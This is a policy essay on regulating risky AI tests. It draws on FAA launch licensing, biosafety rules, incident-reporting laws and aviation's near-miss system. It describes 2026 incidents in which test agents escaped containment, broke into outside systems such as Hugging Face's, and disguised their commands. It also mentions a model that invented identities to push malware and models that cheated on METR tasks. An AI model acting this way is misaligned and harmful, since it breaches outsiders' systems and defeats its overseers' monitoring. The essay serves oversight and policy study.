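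Operators also need insurance. The FAA itself works out the maximum probable loss from third-party claims, within ninety days of a request, under eCFR's *§ 440.7 Determination of maximum probable loss*. For harm to the uninvolved public, it counts any loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance. The required cover can't exceed $500 million or the most that the world market offers at a reasonable cost, whichever is less, according to eCFR. The rules also provide for the government to pay claims above the insured amount, up to $1.5 billion adjusted for inflation since 1989 (roughly $4 billion today), if Congress renews the arrangement and approves the money.

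For a break-in that injures nobody, the limit for critical assets is a better model than a limit on casualties because it concerns loss of function. In the invented containment example, the chance of a breach was 2% with the usual containment and 0.2% with extra containment, so a limit of one in 1,000 would rule out both versions. Under the FAA's approach, the test would also need $100 million of cover, twice what Munich Re offers for errors by AI models, because even a 0.2% chance is far above the threshold of one in ten million.

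### Why AI tests have no usable accident rate

The launch calculation works only if someone can estimate the 5%. The FAA requires an analysis whose results match the record of past mishaps and tests, or are more cautious than that record. Engineers have seen many rockets fail, and physics limits where the debris can fall.

AI testing has no comparable record. Anthropic's review found about one break-in per 47,000 runs, while the British institute found unauthorised action in about one run in 12, a rate nearly 4,000 times as high. The two rates measure different things, since not every unauthorised action is a break-in, and the institute had left the internet open. Rates depend so heavily on the model and the test conditions that neither figure predicts the rate in the next test.

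Collecting better figures for each model would take too long. To be 95% confident that the chance of a breach is below one in 10,000 per run, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a breach and must be sure of detecting any breach that occurs. By the time those runs are finished, the developer may have a new model. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but in July about 700 agents joined the same attack.

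A limit for each run could also allow a lot of harm over many runs. Under a limit of one break-in per 10,000 runs, Anthropic could have had 14 break-ins in its 141,000 runs without exceeding it. A sensible limit would therefore cover a whole programme or a year of testing. The FAA dealt with a related problem in 2016 by making operators add the risks from debris, toxic release and blast into a single total instead of judging each separately.

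Regulators could use other evidence until better rates exist. One option is to assume that containment fails and limit what could happen next. Launch operators must guard against high-consequence events separately from the overall risk, and one way is to show that any foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. A regulator could similarly ask what a model could reach and do after an escape. For a capable hacking model with a route to the internet, the potential harm might be serious enough to bar the test. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer as saying that vulnerable systems are now so easy to find that an AI system can discover them by accident.

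Developers could also hire people to attack the containment before putting the model inside it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend this, and advise using AI systems as the attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. This would reveal weaknesses, though a model might still find one the people missed.

Records of near misses would help too, especially if developers pooled them. For a rocket that has flown fewer than twice, the FAA requires the operator to consider how other new rockets performed in similar circumstances. A developer with a new model could likewise consider its rivals' records. Scanlon and Egan cite METR's finding that frontier models cheated in at least one in six of their successes on METR's hardest tasks. Few of those cases would lead to an escape, but they suggest that models try to get around a test's rules often enough for developers to count the attempts.

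### Biosafety reviews

Biology laboratories manage hazardous work by matching the containment to the hazard, mostly without using accident rates. A manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) describes four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms not known to make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for organisms, such as Ebola virus, that often kill and may have no vaccine or treatment.

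The NIH Guidelines, which date from 1976, set requirements for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material according to its risk. Each institution has a biosafety committee of at least five people, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. Some low-risk experiments are exempt, and for others a scientist only has to notify the committee when work begins. Riskier experiments need the committee's approval first, and a few also need approval from NIH, a government agency.

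OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the nearest equivalent at a developer, but the company's leadership appoints all its members. Adding two outsiders to a committee that approves tests run with safeguards off would be a modest change, and a local committee could act faster than a national agency.

Hazard is harder to classify in AI, because developers often find out what a model can do by testing it. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns*, an opinion article by a security executive, points out that an earlier assessment had rated the cyber risk of Meta's model as no higher than moderate. The model then broke into a real company during further testing. A committee that relied on the rating might have approved lighter containment. Containment for a first test should therefore suit the worst plausible result.

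The biosafety system also has well-known gaps. The NIH Guidelines bind an institution only if it receives NIH support for this kind of research. If it does, they cover all such research there, even privately funded projects. A company that takes no NIH money can ignore them unless another rule applies. A separate law controls a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins regardless of who pays, but officials can enforce it only at laboratories they know about. In December 2022, a local code officer in Reedley, California, discovered an unlicensed private laboratory after noticing a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. A May 2025 executive order directed officials to find ways to govern dangerous research that has no federal funding.

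Committee members often review the work of colleagues, and the quality of review varies between institutions. The public could rarely read the minutes before June 2025, when NIH began requiring institutions to post them. The Guidelines don't cover work with unmodified natural organisms, and no single federal body oversees all high-containment laboratories.

A duty that applied only to federally funded research would miss almost all the important AI developers, because frontier developers don't depend on federal research grants. Congress could impose the duty directly, or the government could make it a condition of buying a developer's products. A purchasing condition would be weaker, since a developer could give up the contracts.

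### Contractors and public testers

A contractor such as Irregular can cause a breach without training a model, so rules that bind only developers would leave a gap. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such terms would help the developer and the contractor work out who had to check what. They would do less for third parties, who usually can't enforce the contract.

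A law could require the developer and its contractor to name one person responsible for containment before each test, and to confirm in writing what the model can reach. The contractor would have to suspend similar tests for all its clients as soon as it found a fault. The developer should remain liable to outsiders even if the contractor made the mistake. Otherwise the developer could hand its most dangerous tests to a small firm that couldn't pay for the damage. These duties would raise the price of testing and might drive some contractors out of a market that already has few.

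Tests run by public bodies carry the same hazards, because a model that enters an outsider's systems can do just as much harm when a government runs the test. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards for them.

Public testers should meet the same standards as private ones, and a different agency should check that they do. Launch licensing is a weak precedent for this, since it doesn't apply to launches that the US government carries out for itself, although federal launch ranges use similar risk limits. A 2014 accident at the CDC is a warning about exemptions. The agency helps write the biosafety manual, but it may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax after a laboratory failed to kill the bacteria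 properly. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, is in a similar position because it helped write the October practices and also tests models. Some of its tests take place in classified settings, so the inspectors would need security clearance.

### Whether limits would drive out useful tests

Requiring permission for revealing tests but not for superficial ones gives developers a reason to run the superficial ones. This is a serious objection to such a rule, because a developer that doesn't know what its model can do may release something dangerous. Nobody has measured how AI developers respond to such rules.

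Some limits reduce what a test can show more than others. Confirming that machines are offline and having someone monitor the test have little effect. A ban on internet access can prevent the behaviour the tester wants to study, and a six-month wait for a licensed facility could make the results useless. A single launch licence can cover many launches over several years, which reduces delay, and a test permit could work the same way. Making the most informative tests compulsory would also help.

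Breaches delay research too. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* notes that after the July attack, OpenAI reported significant engineering costs, delayed its frontier research and moved staff to security work. This suggests that a developer with no limits may not get more testing done, but it isn't conclusive because nobody knows what prevention would have cost.

Biology also shows that strict limits can be temporary. The original NIH Guidelines prohibited several kinds of experiment, and NIH began relaxing them in 1978 as scientists became more confident that the risks were lower than they had feared. Genetic research grew a great deal afterwards. But unlike AI companies, those scientists weren't racing to release a product every few weeks, and much of their funding came from the agency that made the rules.

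A limit that applied only to safety tests could also shift the danger to training. It would not have covered the agents that reached the internet during OpenAI's training runs in May and September 2026, and it might encourage developers to describe hazardous tests as training. The October practices cover both activities. A binding rule should too, and it should apply whenever a capable agent with reduced safeguards has tools that could affect outsiders.

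## What must be reported, to whom and how soon

A limit on dangerous tests is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company hears when a test goes wrong. Supporters of self-governance would leave disclosure to the developer, because they think a legal duty to report would lead companies to look less hard for failures and write less down. Supporters of direct regulation point to 2026, when outsiders often heard about incidents late or only after a journalist asked. A licensed verifier would learn of incidents from inside the company. Courts and insurers would use reports as evidence, which gives a developer the strongest reason to word them cautiously.

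The definitions in the laws passed so far leave out most of what happened in 2026. This is a simpler problem than fear of punishment, which can also prevent reporting.

### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and a death or bodily injury results.
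2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes a death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

New York's amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four categories. The House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act also starts from this list but drops the requirement of death or injury from the categories for model weights and loss of control.

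The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of models with systemic risk must report these incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) specifies the deadline in days and adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches.

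A separate article of the Act covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission (2025) made clear that its draft guidance on that article does not cover the duty on general-purpose models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act with the Code | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds above | The same four | The Act's serious incidents; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The same four, without the injury requirement |
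| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in |
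| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Confidential, but with no express exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

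Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the reporting window among the main differences between the California and New York laws. The laws also start the clock at different points. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as a developer knows enough to suspect an incident, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. California's 15 days run from discovery, which leaves more room for argument about when the clock started.

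Both states require every frontier developer to report, but the penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Halden, the invented company that spends billions and earns little, would have to report but could not be fined for failing to. The FRONTIER Act would let the government fine Halden.

In Europe, the fixed deadlines bind only companies that signed the Code. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Meta had refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties. A developer that hasn't signed must still report without undue delay, but it can argue about what counts as undue.

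### Applying the definitions to three cases

The next table treats all four sets of rules as if they had been in force in the summer of 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| Case | California and New York | EU Act with the Code | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | Almost certainly reportable |
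| One of Anthropic's break-ins during tests by Irregular | Not reportable | Probably, if the breach was "serious" | Uncertain |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare statistics portal | Not reportable on the known facts | Probably not | Uncertain |

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so it falls outside the state reporting categories for model weights and loss of control. The known damage is also far below the $1 billion that would make it a catastrophe.

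The remaining category is deception. Some agents disguised the commands they were running. The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A court could decide otherwise if it read "this behavior" to include any attempt to get around controls. The state would also have to show that the agents were trying to fool OpenAI's own controls or monitoring, and that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use. But OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" would help the state.

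The European Code names cyberattacks as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and its reporting commitment covers a model's entire life cycle. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack, so a report would have been due by 25 July. But under the Code, the Act's definitions override the Code's own wording, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks. OpenAI could argue that a break-in is reportable only if it also did serious harm to property or violated rights that EU law protects. Whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models is also disputed.

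The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", but agents that leave a sealed test and attack a stranger fit any ordinary meaning of the phrase. The harder matter is when OpenAI lost control:

- If it was when responders traced the network alert to the agents on 27 June, a report was due by 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.
- If it was when staff found that agents had taken over the package service on 5 July, a report was due by 8 July, three days before.
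- If it was when OpenAI connected its models with Hugging Face on 20 July, a report was due by 23 July, ten days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

Either of the earlier dates would have let an official ask whether the test was still running. California's deadline, counted from the discovery on 20 July, would have been 4 August.

**An Anthropic break-in.** Again nobody was hurt, and Anthropic reported no attempt by the model to deceive it, so the state laws don't apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could argue that it never lost control, because the model carried out the hacking exercise it was given and people had connected it to the wrong network. Officials could reply that a company doesn't control a model when it doesn't know the model is inside a stranger's computer, and the bill's wording supports either reading.

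All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so none would have started running for Anthropic's break-ins until the company searched its old test runs. The American texts don't require a developer to search. The Code goes a little further by requiring signatories to review other sources, such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, for signs of incidents. None of the four regimes requires a contractor such as Irregular to report, though it may learn of a fault before its clients do.

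The agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal apparently exposed no personal information, so it is hard to describe as serious harm under European law, and it took place outside the EU. Whether it was a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act depends on what OpenAI had told the agent to do, which isn't public. Even if the bill had applied, the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and no one would have been required to tell Australia.

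In a fourth case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to try to trick a software maintainer into accepting malware. California and New York count deception only when a model uses it "against the frontier developer", so this incident falls outside that category.

### Four purposes of a report

People want incident reports for four purposes, and a report that serves one of them well may be poor for the others.

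A warning to the people affected must arrive within hours and list which machines, accounts or passwords to check, but it doesn't need to explain the cause. An alert to government can be almost as short, but it should state whether the danger is continuing and who else might be at risk. To learn from a failure, other developers need to know how it happened, including the embarrassing parts, and finding out can take weeks. Punishment requires proof of who did what and a fair chance for the accused to respond.

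Punishment and learning are the two purposes of reporting that conflict most. If officials can use a report to fine the company, its lawyers will edit the report and may first remove the admissions that would help other developers.

California's form suits an alert to government. It asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the event involved internal use of a model, so other developers could learn little from it. Officials may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention victims or rival developers. New York's 24-hour rule has the same limit, since the urgent report also goes to an authority such as the police, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

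Both states will publish yearly summaries without company names, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Because there are only about six large developers, officials will struggle to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing which company was involved.

The European Code calls for much more. The first report must identify the victim and the chain of events. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. Officials could learn a great deal from these reports. However, the AI Office receives the analysis and can also investigate the developer and propose fines, so the developer has to think about its defence while writing.

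### How aviation separates learning from punishment

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an approach clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

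The FAA responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting near misses. It soon concluded that pilots would speak more freely to an agency that couldn't suspend their licences, and in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA still runs the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts read each report, call the reporter if something is unclear, and then remove names and other identifying details. They send warnings about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, and publish many of the reports in a searchable database.

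A pilot who reports gets limited immunity, except for accidents and crimes. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years, and the report reached NASA within ten days.

After an accident, a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), takes over. The operator must notify it immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence, but it can't fine anyone or write safety rules. It publishes its findings and recommends changes. The manufacturer and airline usually supply technical experts to help establish the facts, while NTSB staff do the analysis. Federal law keeps the NTSB's report on the cause out of lawsuits for damages, but the parties can still use much of the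 factual evidence.

The FAA can still punish violations that it discovers in other ways. Aviation therefore has a way for people to report their own violations, an independent investigator and an enforcer, with rules that limit what information passes between them.

### Whether protected reporting makes people more candid

NASA received roughly 4,800 reports a year in the early years and now gets about 100,000. Some of this growth came from heavier air traffic, easier electronic filing and airlines' own reporting schemes, so it doesn't by itself show that people became more candid. The totals also don't show how often near misses happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

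Denmark's air traffic controllers provide a clearer comparison. They had been reluctant to report mistakes that could bring punishment or publicity. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory, but it kept the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, except in cases such as gross negligence. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, reported that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The new scheme probably covered a wider range of events, so the increase overstates the change in candour, but it is still good evidence that a legal duty to report doesn't have to discourage reporting.

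Unclear definitions can leave incidents unreported even when staff aren't afraid to report them. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often hadn't realised they were supposed to report the events. An AI engineer who has to decide whether an escape is a "loss of control" could easily make the same mistake.

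Reports are also useless if nobody studies them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that the aviation system already had data showing the danger. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial planes had come close to each other there 15,214 times, including 85 times when they were very close.

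The aviation model needs some changes for AI. NASA protects individual pilots who might lose their livelihoods, while the laws on AI require reports from companies. Giving a company the same immunity would remove some of its reason to prevent accidents. It is also much harder to conceal the identity of one developer among six than of one pilot among thousands. A better equivalent would be a confidential channel for the engineers and contractors who run the tests that protects them from discipline for honest mistakes they report. Such a channel would have suited the OpenAI staff who advised on 27 June that the test could continue.

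### Near misses

Legislators could avoid most disputes over "loss of control" by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outsider's system without permission, whatever the model's instructions were. This rule would cover all three cases and the other break-ins at Irregular.

A second rule could cover failures that stay inside the company, using the definition of a "control incident" from the October federal practices. That definition would have covered what OpenAI discovered on 5 July, when there was still time to protect Hugging Face.

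The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". But it calls for information only on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident the developer is already reporting, which is too late to help prevent that incident. Neither state law requires reports of near misses, though New York's office can consider further reporting rules, including rules on information to be provided after an incident.

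A body without power to punish could receive near-miss reports and share the technical lessons with developers and testing contractors. If such a body had explained how agents were misusing a package service, rival developers could have checked their own agents. The Frontier Model Forum can do some of this now, but only for its members and only if they choose to share information.

### Notice to the people affected

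None of the four texts in the table requires a developer to tell a system's owner that the developer's model has broken into it. The Code requires signatories to tell third parties how to report an incident, so information passes from the victim to the developer or the authorities. The American texts would also let members of the public file reports, but victims can report a break-in only if they have noticed it.

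Every US state has a data-breach law that requires organisations that lose certain personal data to notify the people concerned. That duty would fall on Hugging Face, which held the data, and not on the company whose agents took it.

Cybersecurity rules have had a similar weakness. In *Incident reporting*, which explains the need for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the UK government acknowledged that regulated companies had no duty to tell customers who had probably been affected by an incident, so those customers might not know to protect themselves. The regulator also learned of incidents before the national cyber centre did, which delayed technical help.

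A notice rule for AI could require a developer to contact the owner of a computer system within 24 hours of having good reason to believe that its model broke into it. The notice would give the times, the accounts and credentials involved, what the model took or changed, and a person to call. The developer shouldn't wait to learn the cause or ask the owner to sign a confidentiality agreement first. If it can't identify the owner, it could send the notice through a national cyber agency. A contractor that discovers the break-in should have the same duty.

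This would not have helped Hugging Face much, because OpenAI gave notice within a day of recognising its own models. It would help most when a developer already knows about an incident and the victim doesn't. There is some evidence that notice reduces harm. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that state breach-notification laws had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The effect is modest, but notice may help companies more, because they can change a stolen password in minutes, while people whose data has leaked can often do little.

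States might be able to require developers to notify victims even if the July version of the FRONTIER Act passed, because its clause displacing state incident reporting covers reports to governments. But a developer could argue that notice to a victim falls under another clause, which covers disclosures to any person about catastrophic risk.

### Logs and an independent investigator

An early notice can be brief only if the company keeps the full evidence for later. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission is concerned that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and easy to lose or overwrite, so it wants companies to keep track of this information before an incident happens. Signatories to the Code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. California requires developers to keep, for five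 years, any information they redact from published documents, but it has no similar rule for incident logs.

A rule could require a developer to preserve evidence as soon as it suspects a reportable event. The developer would keep records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, the network logs, the scoring program, and the exact version of the model. It could also give an outside body a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code that would come out different if anyone altered the file. The outside body wouldn't see the contents, but an investigator could later use the hashes to check that the files hadn't changed. The hashes wouldn't reveal that someone had falsified a log beforehand, so the developer would have to make them promptly.

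An AI investigation board with the NTSB's powers could have demanded the records that OpenAI left out of the METR and Redwood inquiry, including those on the missed warnings. It would need security-cleared staff and a secure place to examine models. Like any investigator, it should be separate from the agencies that run hazardous tests.

The United States tried a weaker version in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, partly on the NTSB's model. In 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read American officials' email. The board had no subpoena power and relied on Microsoft's cooperation. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another major intrusion. An AI board would therefore need legal power over companies and a statute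 that makes it hard for officials to dissolve it.

The FRONTIER Act would not create an investigator of this kind. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer, but a licensed verifier would carry it out, possibly the same one whose earlier approval was in doubt.

### Protection for employees who report

Outsiders can rarely tell that a developer has failed to report an incident unless somebody inside the company tells them. California's law forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for such disclosures. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, give the employee who made a disclosure monthly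 updates on the investigation, and pass the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties may not qualify, and the staff of a contractor such as Irregular would not. The employee must also have reason to believe that the company broke the frontier AI law, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. A threatened break-in at one company may not meet either condition. This law protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but not those who warn Hugging Face directly.

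California's general whistleblower law covers employees whom SB 53 does not protect if they report violations of the law to the authorities. As Future of Privacy Forum points out, the RAISE Act has no equivalent to SB 53's whistleblower protections, although New York also has a general whistleblower law. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower clause.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader in that it also protects people who work for contractors and suppliers. The Code lists non-retaliation as one sign of a healthy company culture.

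American lawmakers could extend protection to contractors and to anyone who reports unauthorised entry into an outsider's system. They could also let employees give the system's owner the facts needed to stop an attack, while still protecting trade secrets the owner doesn't need. A dishonest employee could abuse this, so the law should require the employee to reasonably believe that the break-in is real.

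### Overload

Officials could receive far more reports than they can read. If a developer ran 141,000 tests, as in Anthropic's review, and found unauthorised actions at the rate the UK AI Security Institute did, it would have more than 11,500 events to report. At the rate Anthropic found break-ins, it would have three break-ins to report. A sensible rule would require an individual report for each break-in or serious control incident, and a monthly summary of the rest.

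Companies also worry about filing duplicate reports. Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* describes the many deadlines that can apply in Europe. For example, a manufacturer that learns of a severe incident affecting its product's security must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The AI rules have their own deadlines and recipients.

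A single form that officials share would solve much of this. California and New York already let their agencies accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard in place of state rules. New York would still require companies to send it a copy of the report when they file it with the federal government.

### Disclosure of weaknesses

A report that explains how agents escaped could help someone else's agents escape, which is a good reason to delay publishing some details. It doesn't justify keeping the incident from its victim, who mostly needs facts about its own systems. If the agents used a flaw in another company's software, a suitable delay would be the 90 days that many security researchers give a company to fix a flaw before they publish it.

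The government's collection of reports would also attract thieves. California restricts reports about internal use of models to staff who need to see them. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule that also covers incident reports, but the Act exempts only the verifiers' assessments and related material from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Officials could probably withhold much of an incident report under FOIA's general exemptions for trade secrets and law enforcement. An express exemption for incident reports, with a time limit, would be clearer and would let the public read them once the danger had passed.

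### Self-incrimination

American companies have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves, though their employees do. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made drivers stop after an accident and give their names, even though this could help the police. European competition law similarly lets the Commission demand facts and documents, but doesn't let it force a company to admit that it broke the law. According to act legal, the Commission's view is that reporting a serious AI incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this holds in practice.

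Reporting an incident may cost a developer more than concealing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer that reports a break-in must pay $1 million in compensation and $4 million in fines, and that a concealed break-in comes to light a quarter of the time. Reporting costs $5 million. With a further $1 million penalty for failing to report, as in California, concealment costs $6 million if the break-in is discovered, or $1.5 million on average.

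The penalty for silence would have to exceed $15 million to make reporting cheaper than concealment. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would pass that amount after 15 days of concealment. A law could instead waive the $4 million fine for developers that report promptly, but still require them to pay compensation. Reporting would then cost $1 million, while concealment would cost $1.25 million on average even without a penalty for silence.

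The waiver would weaken the incentive to prevent break-ins, because a careless developer that reported promptly would pay only $1 million. Aviation limits this problem by refusing the waiver for deliberate violations and for a second violation within five years, and an AI law could do the same. OpenAI's agents broke out of containment several times in 2026, so the company would probably have used up its waiver within weeks.
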